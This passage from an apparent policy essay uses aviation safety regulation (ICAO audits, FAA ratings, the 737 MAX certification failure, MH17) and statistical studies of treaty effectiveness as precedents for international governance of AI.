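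The treaty contains some penalties. The Council can rule on a dispute between states about the Convention, and either side can appeal. If the Council then finds that an airline is defying the final decision, Article 87 requires every member to close its airspace to that airline. Article 88 requires the Assembly to suspend the voting rights of a state in default. But these penalties follow a formal dispute, and governments have brought few. They are of little use when a state's regulator has too few inspectors but no other state has brought a dispute.

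A stronger ICAO would have needed its own inspectors and the authority to ground national airlines. The United States had said in Chicago that it would accept an international body that set technical standards, but not one that regulated commerce. Grounding an airline is a safety decision with large commercial effects, so few governments would have left it to foreigners.

### The approvals behind one flight

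An Airbus A320 that a Mexican airline flies from Mexico City to Los Angeles needs approvals from three authorities.

| Approval | Who gives it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Type certificate | European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) | The design meets the safety rules |
| Certificate of airworthiness | Mexico, if the aircraft is on its register | This particular aircraft matches the design and is fit to fly |
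| Air operator certificate | Mexico | The airline has suitable staff, training, maintenance and procedures |
| Pilot licences | Mexico | The crew are competent to fly this type of aircraft |
| Permission to serve the United States | American authorities | The foreign airline may fly the route |

Type certification of a new airliner takes years. The manufacturer and the regulator first agree which requirements apply, and they add special conditions for features that the existing rules do not cover. The manufacturer must then use calculations, laboratory tests and test flights to show that the design meets each requirement. For example, it must show that everyone could leave a full aircraft within 90 seconds using only half the exits. The regulator reviews the evidence and carries out some checks itself before issuing the certificate. The manufacturer also needs a separate approval for its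 factory, for which it must show that the factory can build every aircraft to the same design.

Mexico can accept EASA's findings about an airliner instead of repeating the examination. Few countries have enough engineers to examine a whole airliner themselves. But a mistake by the certifying authority can affect every country that relies on its findings, as happened with the Boeing 737 MAX.

The operator's certificate covers the airline. Mexican officials review its manuals, crew training, maintenance contracts and managers before it starts flying, and they continue to inspect it afterwards. An airline with sound aircraft can still fail if it maintains them poorly or lets exhausted pilots fly.

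When the aircraft arrives in Los Angeles, American officials can inspect its documents. They do not have to test the pilots again, because Article 33 provides that certificates from the country of registration "shall be recognized as valid". This applies only if that country's requirements are "equal to or above the minimum standards" set under the Convention. An American regulator that believes Mexico does not meet those standards therefore has grounds to stop relying on Mexican certificates.

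Leasing complicates the division of responsibility, because an aircraft on the Irish register may spend years flying for an airline in Asia. Irish inspectors would then be responsible for an aircraft they rarely see. ICAO's *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (2000) includes Article 83 bis, a later addition that allows the two governments to transfer some of these duties to the airline's home state.

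### Who enforces the standards?

National regulators can suspend a licence, ground an aircraft or, in many countries, fine an airline. A weak regulator is harder to deal with, since it is unlikely to report its own failures.

ICAO began mandatory safety audits of its member states in 1999. Its auditors examine the government's oversight system and do not certify individual airlines. They use several hundred standard questions, such as whether inspectors have the legal power to ground an aircraft and whether the regulator has enough trained staff. ICAO publishes each state's score, which is the percentage of applicable questions whose answers the auditors found satisfactory.

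The auditors raise a *significant safety concern* if a state lets an airline or other certificate holder keep operating below the minimum standards and this creates an immediate risk to international aviation. The state first has a chance to fix the problem. If it does not, ICAO publishes the concern so that other governments, insurers and passengers can react. A state with a high overall score can still receive a significant safety concern for one serious failure in licensing airlines.

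Since 1992, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has run its own programme to assess whether regulators in countries whose airlines fly to the United States, or want to, meet ICAO's standards. It gives countries that meet them a Category 1 rating. If a country falls to Category 2, its airlines can usually keep their existing American services but cannot add new ones, and American airlines cannot sell seats on its airlines' flights under their own flight numbers (codesharing).

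The European Union publishes a list of airlines that it bans or restricts. It adopted the system after an Egyptian charter airliner crashed in January 2004, killing 148 people, most of them French. Switzerland had already banned the airline, but many of the passengers had no way of knowing. The European Commission now decides which airlines to list, with the help of national experts. It can ban a single airline, allow it to use only certain aircraft, or ban every airline that a country certifies. The public list also warns travellers about airlines that never fly to Europe.

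Both systems depend on control of access to a large market. Losing access to American or European airports is expensive, but a small country that excluded American airlines would mostly hurt its own travellers. Countries whose airlines fly only domestic routes have less to fear from either list. The countries with large markets are therefore both members of the international system and its main enforcers, and nobody can put the same pressure on them.

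### Thailand and Mexico lose their ratings

Thailand's airlines had grown faster than the government's ability to supervise them. An ICAO audit in early 2015 found serious weaknesses in how the country certified its airlines. Japan and South Korea responded that spring by refusing new routes and charter flights from Thai airlines, which had to cancel trips they had already sold. ICAO published a significant safety concern in June, and in December the FAA lowered Thailand to Category 2. The European Union examined the same problems but decided not to ban Thai airlines.

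The Thai government replaced its old aviation department with a new regulator, hired foreign experts and re-examined the country's international airlines. Some smaller airlines had to stop flying abroad until they passed. ICAO lifted its concern in October 2017, a little over two years after publishing it. The FAA did not restore Category 1 until April 2025, more than nine years after the downgrade.

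Thai airlines had little immediate reason to care about the American downgrade, because none had flown to the United States since Thai Airways ended its Los Angeles service weeks earlier. But they lost business straight away because of the restrictions in Japan and South Korea.

Mexico had much more at stake when the FAA lowered its rating in May 2021 after finding that the Mexican regulator fell short of several ICAO standards. Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but could not add any, and Delta had to remove its flight numbers from flights operated by its partner Aeromexico. Travel between the two countries was recovering quickly from the pandemic, and American airlines could add flights to meet the demand. Even well-run Mexican airlines were affected, because the FAA was rating the government that supervised them.

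Mexico changed its aviation law, worked with FAA specialists to correct the problems, and regained Category 1 in September 2023, after almost 28 months. Its recovery from an earlier downgrade, in 2010, took about four months, so the size of the American market alone cannot explain how long a recovery takes. The time also depends on what is wrong and how much a government is willing to spend.

The aim in both countries was to repair the regulator, and foreign experts helped. A downgrade is based on how well a government supervises its airlines, not on how many crashes they have, so it can impose large costs before anyone is hurt. A preventive system should act that early, but doing so makes its benefit hard to prove.

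### Investigating accidents without assigning blame

When an aircraft from one member state has a serious accident in another, Article 26 requires the country where it happened to investigate. The country of registration may send observers and is entitled to the findings. Annex 13, ICAO's standards for accident investigation, also gives a formal role to the countries of the airline, the designer and the manufacturer. If the Mexican A320 crashed near Los Angeles, American investigators would lead, and Mexican and French investigators would take part with advisers from the airline and Airbus.

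This arrangement brings together the people who know the aircraft with those who control the wreckage. It also gives several governments access to the evidence, which makes it harder for any one of them to hide an embarrassing cause. The lead country should send a preliminary report within 30 days and try to publish the final one within a year.

Under Annex 13, the only purpose of an accident investigation is to prevent further accidents. Investigators look for causes and do not decide who is legally to blame. Disciplining a pilot who selected the wrong setting would leave the next crew with the same confusing control, so investigators ask why the mistake was easy to make, whether training had covered it and why no warning alerted the pilot.

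Police and courts can still pursue negligence or crime, but Annex 13 calls for keeping those proceedings separate from the safety investigation. It also restricts the use of cockpit recordings and witness statements for other purposes, because people may stop speaking freely if their words could be used to convict them. National law does not always give this protection, and bereaved families may reasonably want someone to answer for the deaths. Investigators issue safety recommendations, which regulators and companies can reject.

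Confidential reporting is meant to uncover dangers before they cause an accident. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood an approach instruction and descended too early. A United Airlines crew had made the same mistake about six weeks earlier and narrowly avoided a crash. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

The United States set up a national reporting system in 1976. Pilots, controllers and others send reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them. Its staff remove identifying details and issue warnings about hazards that other crews might meet. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days, but this protection does not cover accidents or crimes. Because reporting is voluntary, the reports cannot be used to measure how common a problem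 is, but a single report can reveal a danger nobody had noticed.

### Why the industry wants common rules

Airlines need many countries to accept the same aircraft and crew. Without common minimum standards, every pair of governments would have to agree whether to trust each other's certificates, which would mean 18,528 separate arrangements among 193 states. Under the Chicago Convention, each state can instead compare its rules with one set of standards.

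Manufacturers benefit because they can sell one basic design around the world. Countries still ask for some changes, but building a separate cockpit for each market would be ruinously expensive. Leasing companies want to be able to move an aircraft to an airline in another country when a contract ends, so they need maintenance records that the next regulator will accept. Insurers use valid certificates and licences as a basic check on risk, and commonly make them a condition of cover.

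Businesses also needed predictable rules on who pays after an accident. ICAO's *Building on a Strong Foundation* recounts that governments began discussing airlines' legal obligations at an international conference in Paris in 1925, almost twenty years before they met in Chicago.

The companies have a stronger interest in common rules than in strict ones. A manufacturer gains from a single standard even if it is too weak, and may lobby against an expensive safety requirement. Established airlines may welcome costly rules that keep out new competitors. The governments of Thailand and Mexico, which had to pay for inspectors, both let supervision fall below the minimum, even though their countries' airlines would lose money if foreign governments stopped trusting the regulators.

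Airlines have added checks of their own. The International Air Transport Association, the industry's main trade body, launched a common audit of airlines' safety management in 2003 and later made passing it a condition of membership. Airlines use the results when choosing codeshare partners, because passengers may blame the airline that sold them a ticket for a crash on its partner's aircraft.

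## How much safer did flying become, and where has the system failed?

Flying is about 39 times safer than it was in the late 1960s and 1970s. Arnold Barnett, a professor of management science at MIT, and Jan Reig Torra measured the risk by dividing the number of passengers killed by the number who boarded. They included deaths from attacks as well as accidents. MIT News' *Study* gives their worldwide results.

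| Period | Boardings for each passenger killed |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 350,000 |
| 1978–1987 | 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 13.7 million |

The risk of death per boarding fell by about 7% a year, which halves it every decade (0.93¹⁰ ≈ 0.48). Barnett prefers this measure to deaths per mile because passengers want to know how likely they are to die on their next flight. Most accidents happen near take-off or landing, so counting deaths per mile makes long flights look safer than short ones.

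Barnett and Reig Torra also divided the world into three groups of countries. The first includes the United States, the European Union, China and Japan, and the second includes India, Brazil and Mexico. In 2018–2022, the risk in both was about 1 in 80 million. In the rest of the world it was roughly 1 in 2 million, which is 36.5 times as high as in the first group and close to the world average twenty years earlier. The researchers grouped countries by their safety records, so some of this gap comes from the method. But Barnett also found a large gap in an earlier comparison that grouped countries by economic development, in slides published by the aviation research consortium NEXTOR (2019). In 2008–2015, the risk was 1 in 20 million in rich countries and 1 in 1 million in the least developed ones.

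### Why one crash can change a year's figures

In 2025 airlines had fewer accidents than in 2024, but more people died. The three main counts differ because each covers different flights. ICAO counts scheduled flights by aeroplanes over 5.7 tonnes. The International Air Transport Association (IATA, 2026) includes charter and cargo flights but leaves out piston aircraft and accidents with minor damage. The Flight Safety Foundation's *2025 Safety Report* (2026) covers airliners of all types.

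| Count for 2025 | Accidents | Fatal accidents | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICAO | 85 | 4 | 387, including people on the ground |
| IATA | 51 | 8 | 394 on board |
| Flight Safety Foundation | 101 | 12 | 420 on board |

An Air India Boeing 787 that crashed after take-off from Ahmedabad in June 2025 accounted for 260 of the 387 deaths ICAO counted that year. The death rate rose from 65 per billion passengers in 2024 to 78 in 2025, but would have fallen to about 26 without that crash.

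Fatal accidents are also few enough for chance to affect the yearly count. If airlines average seven a year and each is independent of the others, the Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counting rare events, gives about a one in six chance of ten or more in a year, and about the same chance of four or fewer. ICAO counted ten in 2024 and four in 2025. It called the fall a significant achievement, but chance could explain it.

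Deaths vary even more from year to year, because one airliner may carry ten people and another three hundred. Barnett's *Aviation Safety* reports that eight of more than four billion passengers on scheduled flights died in accidents in 2017. ICAO (2025) counted 72 deaths in 2023 and 296 in 2024. Averages over several years are more informative. IATA reports one fatal accident per 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 and one per 5.6 million in 2021–2025.

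Worldwide rates for 2026 will not be available until 2027, but a crash that nearly happened this year would have dominated them. On 30 September a co-pilot stabbed his captain on a Flydubai flight to Israel, apparently trying to crash the plane. Passengers restrained him and a reserve crew landed it in Saudi Arabia, according to The Irish Times' *Flydubai flight* (2026). More than 170 people were on board, over twice as many as ICAO counted killed in all of 2023.

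### How much credit do the rules deserve?

Aircraft improved greatly over the same period. Jet engines fail less often than piston engines did, weather radar lets crews avoid storms, and simulators let them practise emergencies that would be too dangerous to stage in the air. Airbus' *Fatal Accidents* treats the technology in each new generation of aircraft as a key reason for the falling accident rate, but Airbus sells new aircraft and so has an interest in that conclusion. Airlines had their own commercial reason to buy safer planes. Barnett credits technology, training and the work of American regulators and investigators, but does not estimate how much each contributed.

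Some of the credit for safer flying cannot be divided between technology and regulation, because regulation helped to spread the technology. A device that warns pilots when they are flying towards the ground was on the market by the early 1970s, and a few airlines bought it voluntarily. After the 1974 TWA crash near Washington, the FAA required it on large American airliners, including those of airlines that would not otherwise have bought it.

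Airlines flying similar aircraft have very different safety records, which technology alone cannot explain. *Airline Safety* found that, from 1979 to 1986, American jet carriers that started up after the government stopped controlling fares and routes in 1978 averaged twelve times the death risk per flight of the established airlines. Most of the new carriers had no fatal crashes, so the average depended on a few accidents. Congress had kept the safety rules when it removed the economic controls, so the gap suggests that the same rules do not make inexperienced airlines as safe as established ones.

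The American record also offers some evidence that a deliberate safety programme can work. In the late 1990s the FAA set a target of cutting the fatality rate on scheduled flights by 80% from its 1994–1996 level by 2007. Government and industry specialists studied past accidents together and chose which hazards to tackle first. Barnett's slides show that the risk per flight fell by 95%, from 1 in 2.9 million to 1 in 56.1 million in 2007–2015. Part of that fall was probably luck, since several large airliners had crashed in the FAA's baseline years.

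Airlines that pass IATA's safety audit had 0.98 accidents per million flights in 2025, against 2.55 for other airlines. IATA's *2025 Full Year Accident Update* (2026) notes that airlines outside the audit mostly fly smaller turboprops, which had about four times the accident rate of jets. But the type of aircraft does not explain the whole difference. Among turboprops, IATA's members, which must pass the audit, had 1.08 accidents per million flights, while the world average was 4.08. For jets, the figures were 0.70 and 1.03.

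Even this comparison does not show that the audit prevents accidents. Careful, well-funded airlines are more likely to apply and to pass, and many fly from better airports. IATA runs the audit and has an interest in showing its value. Its figures for deaths are also unstable. In 2024 IATA's measure of passengers' risk of dying was zero for airlines outside the audit and above zero for those inside it, but in 2025 the risk was higher for airlines outside it.

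ICAO reports that states' average audit score reached 69% in 2025, with the worst weaknesses in fixing known problems, keeping qualified staff and carrying out inspections. These scores pose a similar problem. A country with a low score usually also has less money for runways, radar and new aircraft, so a link between scores and crashes would not show how much better supervision would help. Mark Searle, IATA's safety director, nevertheless thinks supervision is now the main problem. He argues in Cyprus Mail's *Smart tech and human skill key to future air travel safety* (2026) that the next big improvement will come from applying existing standards consistently, not from writing more of them.

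Better machines probably account for much of the long decline in risk. The rules helped mainly by making weaker airlines and countries adopt what the best ones had already learned. This made flying safer, but nobody can reliably estimate by how much.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

A Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed near Ejere, killing all 157. Both aircraft were almost new and had valid certificates from the FAA, probably the most respected aviation regulator in the world.

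Boeing developed the MAX to compete with a new, more efficient Airbus. It chose to update the 737, which first flew in 1967, instead of designing a new aircraft. The FAA approved the first MAX, the 12th derivative of the 737, in March 2017 by amending the existing certificate, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020). Updating the 737 saved Boeing time and let it promise airlines that pilots of older 737s would not need expensive simulator training.

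The MAX had larger engines, mounted further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some steep manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS to push it back down. The original design acted only at high speed and needed signals from two kinds of sensor. During development Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, let it move the tail about four times as far and made it depend on a single sensor that measures the angle of the oncoming air. On both flights that sensor failed, so MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots struggled to raise it.

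American law allows the FAA to delegate certification work to a manufacturer's employees, who check designs and test results on the FAA's behalf while the manufacturer pays their salaries. The FAA keeps the final decision and can choose which questions to examine itself, but it left the detailed safety assessment of MCAS to Boeing. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise a false activation and respond within seconds. One of its own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had called the result catastrophic. Boeing officially rated the failure as less serious, so its engineers did not have to design the system to survive the loss of one sensor.

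The FAA officials responsible for pilot training approved leaving MCAS out of the manual without knowing that Boeing had made it much more powerful. Experts from nine foreign aviation authorities, who reviewed the certification with the FAA and NASA in 2019, concluded that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess it independently. In a harsher 2020 report, Democratic staff of the House committee blamed production pressure, bad assumptions, concealment, the conflicting duties of Boeing employees who represented the FAA, and Boeing's influence over its regulator, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020). Republicans on the committee called the report partisan, according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*.

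Other failures contributed to the crashes. Lion Air had fitted a badly calibrated sensor, and investigators examined how the crews responded to several alarms at once. But aircraft designers are supposed to allow for faulty parts and confused pilots.

After the first 737 MAX crash, the FAA told airlines to remind pilots of the procedure for a runaway tail control, and Boeing began to rewrite the software. In an internal analysis from December 2018, the FAA estimated that without a fix the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on the fix.

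Other countries grounded it first after the second crash:

| Date in March 2019 | Action |
|---|---|
| 11 | China, then Indonesia, ground the MAX; the FAA says it is still airworthy |
| 12 | Singapore, Australia, Britain and then the whole European Union follow |
| 13 | Canada grounds it, then the United States |

Commercial or political motives may have made the decisions easier for China, which was in a trade dispute with the United States, and for Europe, where Airbus is based. The FAA said it wanted evidence that the two crashes were connected. By 13 March satellite data showed that the two aircraft had followed similar flight paths, and Canada and the United States both cited it.

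The FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020, after Boeing made MCAS compare two sensors and limited how often it could act. The FAA also required simulator training for pilots. The European regulator did its own review, asked for additional changes and waited until January 2021 to clear the plane. Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights with the MAX until 2023.

In December 2020, Congress required manufacturers to tell the FAA about systems like MCAS. The law also requires the FAA to approve each of the manufacturers' employees who act on its behalf, and bars companies from putting undue pressure on them. Congress still let these employees do certification work because the FAA would otherwise need far more engineers. An official advisory committee had also found in 2020 that this system was sound overall and that removing it would not have made the MAX safer. Before the law passed,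 the FAA had stopped Boeing from issuing the final airworthiness certificate for each new MAX. It let Boeing resume some of that work in September 2025.

The reforms concentrated on design, but the next serious failure was in manufacturing. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 in flight because workers had not refitted the bolts that held it. Nobody died. This time the FAA grounded similar aircraft within a day and later limited how many MAXs Boeing could build.

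The courts have done less to hold Boeing to account. The Justice Department had charged it with conspiring to defraud the FAA, but a judge dismissed the case in November 2025 after the two sides made a deal. According to AVweb's *Boeing 737 MAX Victim-Fund Payments Set To Begin*, the deal includes $444.5 million for the families of the 346 dead, on top of $500 million from an earlier agreement. In July 2026, an appeals court ruled that shareholders who accuse Boeing of exaggerating its commitment to safety could not yet sue as a group (Stempel, 2026, *US appeals court decertifies Boeing class action stemming from MAX 9 blowout*).

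### Regulators who depend on others

*Regulatory capture*, in which a regulator serves the industry it is supposed to control, can happen without bribery. The FAA relied on Boeing because Boeing's engineers understood the aircraft better and greatly outnumbered the officials supervising them. Even an honest regulator in that position can approve something dangerous if the company's employees don't mention a crucial change. Delegation is hard to avoid when the technology is complicated, but the regulator needs enough experts of its own to notice wrong assumptions, and company employees need protection when they report bad news.

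Other countries depended on the FAA in turn. Suppose a regulator has a one in ten chance of missing a dangerous flaw. If a second, equally skilled regulator examines the aircraft independently, the chance that both miss it is one in a hundred. If a hundred regulators accept the first one's certificate without examining the aircraft, the chance is still one in ten. Mutual recognition saves a great deal of work, but the additional approvals may not make a dangerous flaw any more likely to be caught.

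Sovereignty partly made up for this weakness in March 2019, because China could close its airspace to the MAX without permission from the FAA or ICAO. A single world regulator might have grounded the aircraft everywhere on the first day, but it might also have kept it flying everywhere while waiting for American evidence.

### When governments break the rules on purpose

The aviation system can help a government that wants safe flights but lacks inspectors. It has much less power over a government that attacks, diverts or seizes an aircraft for political reasons.

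On 17 July 2014 a Russian-made Buk missile shot down Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine, killing all 298 people on board. Ukraine had closed the airspace there only up to 32,000 feet, and the aircraft was flying 1,000 feet higher. ICAO's rules worked well enough for the technical investigation, which Ukraine handed to the Netherlands, the country that had lost the most citizens. Dutch investigators identified the weapon. But ICAO could not punish anyone. Russia vetoed a UN tribunal, and in 2022 a Dutch court convicted two Russians and a Ukrainian in their absence.

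The Netherlands and Australia brought a case against Russia to the ICAO Council that year. They relied on Article 3 bis of the Chicago Convention, which bars states from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight. ICAO's members had added it after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983. In May 2025, eleven years after the attack, the Council found that Russia had broken its obligations. It was the first time the Council had decided the merits of a dispute between member states. Russia rejected the finding and appealed to the International Court of Justice. The Council could not make Russia pay or hand over the convicted men.

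The investigation of MH17 did not stop armed forces from endangering airliners either. Iranian forces shot down a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran in January 2020, killing 176 people. IATA says that governments still need to share warnings and close dangerous airspace more promptly. It also reports that *spoofing*, in which false satellite navigation signals mislead an aircraft about its position, was almost three times as common in 2025 as in 2023.

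In May 2021 air traffic controllers in Belarus told the crew of a Ryanair flight from Athens to Vilnius that there was a bomb on board. The crew landed in Minsk. There was no bomb, but police arrested the opposition journalist Roman Protasevich and his girlfriend. ICAO sent investigators, but Belarus withheld some of the records they wanted. Their case became much stronger after a controller who had been on duty left the country and gave them recordings. In July 2022 the ICAO Council condemned Belarus for unlawful interference with the flight. ICAO could not free the prisoners or ban Belarusian airlines from European airspace, though the European Union had already banned them from its own.

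Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 led to a dispute over hundreds of foreign-owned aircraft. Western sanctions required leasing companies to end their contracts with Russian airlines and take the planes back. Most stayed in Russia, and a new law let the airlines register them there although many were still registered in Bermuda or Ireland. Under Article 18 of the Convention, an aircraft cannot be validly registered in more than one state. Bermuda suspended its airworthiness certificates because its inspectors could no longer check the aircraft, and ICAO published a significant safety concern about Russia. In doing so, they warned other countries and made many international flights impractical, but the airlines kept using the planes at home. ICAO could not repossess them, so the owners sued their insurers or settled with Russian companies.

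Russia has still faced penalties for its conduct. It failed to win re-election to the ICAO Council in 2022, and its airlines lost many foreign routes and much of their access to Western spare parts. Other governments imposed most of these penalties, and Russia's leaders evidently thought the war was worth them.

### Learning from disasters that the world survived

Critics of the comparison with AI point out that the aviation industry learned from crashes. The deadliest accident, a collision between two jumbo jets on a runway in Tenerife in 1977, killed 583 people. After the investigation, controllers and pilots adopted clearer phrases for take-off, and airlines trained junior crew members to challenge their captains. Critics argue that an AI disaster might be too large to recover from, or might leave nobody able to apply the lesson.

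Learning from crashes is unreliable even in aviation. Only 140 of 268 investigations into accidents from 2018 to 2023 were complete when IATA raised the matter with ICAO in 2025, according to AVweb's *Half of International Air Accident Probes Lack Final Reports*. The Flight Safety Foundation found final reports for only 41% of fatal airline accidents between 2020 and 2024. States in Africa, the region with the highest accident rate, completed 19% of the reports required of them for 2019–2023, by IATA's count.

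The aviation industry learns from disasters, but also from pilots' reports of mistakes that hurt nobody and from the failure analysis that manufacturers must do before an aircraft carries passengers. Regulators usually interpret the rule on catastrophic failures of an airliner's systems to mean that they must occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Nobody can test this by flying, because at 38 million flights a year and an assumed two hours per flight, the world's airlines would need about 13 years to accumulate a billion hours. Engineers instead estimate the risk from tests of components and models of how failures combine. Developers and regulators could use similar methods for AI, and small AI incidents can also provide warnings.

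But such methods depend heavily on past experience. Engineers can estimate how often a sensor fails because thousands of similar sensors have already failed. The 737 MAX also shows how people can miss a warning. The evening before the Lion Air crash, a different crew had the same fault on the same aircraft. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit helped them regain control and they landed safely, but their report did not fully describe what had happened, and the next crew took off without knowing about it. After that crew crashed, the FAA knew about the danger but accepted the risk of another accident while Boeing prepared a fix.

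The objection is therefore right about any failure that could be irreversible the first time it happens. Aviation is a good precedent for AI failures that are limited in scale, frequent enough to study and open to outside investigators. To prevent an irreversible failure, regulators would have to stop a system after only a near miss or a forecast, whereas the FAA did not ground the MAX even after 189 people had died.

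## Does international regulation always fail?

International regulation does not always fail. The parties to the Montreal Protocol have ended nearly all production of the chemicals they set out to ban, and few critics deny it. People who say international rules don't work usually have a more specific complaint, and the three precedents are much stronger evidence against some of these complaints than against others.

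### Five complaints

Some critics complain that states sign treaties and then ignore them. Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, quote Hans Morgenthau, a leading realist who explained what states do mainly by power and interest, as writing that states keep their bargains "as long as it is in their interest". The political scientist Beth Simmons points out that Morgenthau also accepted that states obey international law fairly often. The complaint fits human rights treaties best. According to *Effects of the Convention on the Rights of the Child*, many governments adopt these treaties sincerely, but others may ratify them to join an international organisation or deflect criticism, with no intention of keeping them. The Soviet Union similarly built smallpox weapons while taking part in the WHO's system.

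A subtler complaint is that states keep their treaties because they promise only what they would have done anyway. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argue in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (1996) that this is true of most treaties that require states to reduce something harmful, such as tariffs or weapons. Their argument is the most serious of the five and started a debate, described below.

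Other critics think nobody can hold back a useful technology. Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, argued in his 2016 book *The Inevitable* that bans on such technologies usually backfire and are temporary at best. The three precedents are weak evidence against his view, because manufacturers gave up CFCs once they had substitutes, hardly anyone needed the smallpox virus, and aviation regulators wanted more flying. Nuclear power is a better counterexample. Reactors supply about a fifth of America's electricity, but The Spectator Australia notes that many energy analysts blame centralised regulators for the slowdown in licensing new ones. If those analysts are right, a government can hold back a useful technology and later regret it. But this was one government acting within its own borders, and other countries went on building reactors.

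Slowness is a separate worry. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, has written about the "pacing problem", the growing gap between new technologies and the laws that govern them. He recommends governing with more flexible instruments, such as codes of conduct. Treaties are especially slow. *The WHO FCTC's lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health*, an article on the WHO's tobacco treaty, warns that negotiations are expensive, may fail and bring benefits only relatively far in the future. The tobacco treaty's parties adopted a protocol against illicit trade in 2012, but it did not take effect until 2018.

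How quickly governments must act depends on the danger. They signed the Montreal Protocol thirteen years after Molina and Rowland's warning about CFCs. That was soon enough, because the damage built up gradually and the ozone layer can recover. A similar delay might be too long for a technology that changes as fast as AI.

The remaining complaint is that regulators end up serving the industry they regulate. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries usually get the regulation they want, and that it is "designed and operated primarily for" their benefit. He was writing about American rules, such as limits on oil imports, and he allowed for exceptions, such as heavy taxes on whiskey. The FAA's reliance on Boeing during the certification of the 737 MAX shows that safety regulation carries the same risk.

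The ozone treaty made a smaller concession to industry. American farmers used the pesticide methyl bromide to fumigate strawberry fields and lobbied hard to keep it. The parties allowed exemptions where a ban would cause "significant market disruption", and some American growers kept using the chemical for about a decade after the 2005 deadline. But rules that serve an industry can still work. DuPont expected to profit from replacing CFCs, and its support made the phase-out easier.

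### Counting treaties

The broadest statistical evidence comes from *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022). Over ten years, Hoffman's team went through 24,096 records from 11 databases and found 224 studies that had measured a treaty's effects quantitatively, as Hoffman describes in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. Only about 82 reported their results in enough detail to combine, according to Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, an interview with his co-author Mathieu Poirier. The analysis covered 53 treaties.

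These studies measured outcomes as different as trade flows, vaccination and child labour. To compare them, the researchers converted each result into a *z-statistic*, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error, a measure of how uncertain the estimate is. A z-statistic shows how clearly an effect can be distinguished from chance, not how large it is. If a study finds that a treaty cut emissions by 10%, with a standard error of 5 percentage points, z is 2, a value that chance alone rarely produces. A 1% cut with a standard error of half a percentage point also gives a z of 2.

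The team pooled the results for six policy areas. Treaties on trade and finance had a clear effect in the intended direction, while treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security did not. The analysis counts a group of treaties as failing if researchers cannot distinguish its average effect from zero, but this does not prove that the effect is zero. If a study estimates a 10% cut in emissions with a standard error of 8 points, the 95% confidence interval runs from a 26% cut to a 6% increase, so the treaty might be very useful or slightly harmful. In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman concede that many treaties either have not worked or have been "insufficiently studied", which is a much weaker claim than their title.

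Comparing countries inside and outside a treaty can also mislead, because the two groups differ in other ways. In *Do We Really Know the WTO Cures Cancer?*, Chaudoin, Hays and Hicks (2016) used 94 statistical models from 16 studies to test whether belonging to the World Trade Organization (WTO) or its predecessor, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), appeared to affect outcomes that had little or no theoretical connection with membership. They found a significant effect on 34% of these outcomes. If the models had accounted properly for the differences between members and non-members, only about 5% should have shown a significant effect, by chance. Tests of a convention on trade in endangered species produced a similarly high rate of false results.

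This weakens the evidence for the trade treaties' success. Poirier and Hoffman list a fall in child labour among the largest benefits linked to the GATT, but such models can produce this kind of result by mistake. The apparent harms have the same problem. Poirier and Hoffman describe the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child as the treaty with the most harmful effects, including more child labour, but Simmons found weak evidence that ratifying it raised measles vaccination.

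The study also leaves out much of what matters for AI. It covers only treaties among more than two countries, so it excludes New START, under which the United States and Russia limited their nuclear arsenals. It also excludes the smallpox rules, which rest on resolutions rather than a treaty. Near-universal treaties are hard to evaluate with the study's method because few or no countries remain outside them to compare with members.

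### What enforcement adds

Hoffman and colleagues also looked at four design features of treaties outside trade and finance: complaint procedures, oversight, transparency and enforcement. They found that enforcement was the only one of the four that made treaties work better. Poirier defines enforcement as the prospect of a specific penalty from a court, committee or other legal authority. Examples include financial sanctions and expulsion from a treaty body. Hoffman concludes that new treaties outside trade and finance are unlikely to be "worth their considerable effort" if they lack enforcement.

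That conclusion goes further than the evidence. If none of the four features made any difference and the tests were independent, there would still be a 19% chance that at least one would appear significant at the usual 5% level (1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.19). The researchers' protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, shows that they planned to examine enforcement before they began, so they did not simply search the results for a pattern. A more serious problem is that governments choose whether to include penalties. They may accept them mainly in treaties they already intend to keep, in which case the penalties would accompany success without causing it.

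Studies that measured a treaty's effects from signature found larger effects than studies that measured them from ratification or entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman infer that negotiations change behaviour, because officials meet, campaigners get involved and journalists pay attention. But governments might also sign when they have already decided to change course, as Downs and colleagues would expect.

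### Do states only keep easy promises?

Lawyers often repeat the legal scholar Louis Henkin's remark that almost all nations keep almost all their obligations "almost all of the time". Two other legal scholars, Chayes and Chayes, doubt that anyone could prove this. They ask how to weigh Iraq's respect for its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. They still recommend assuming that states tend to comply, because they think this assumption is the more useful starting point for improving treaties.

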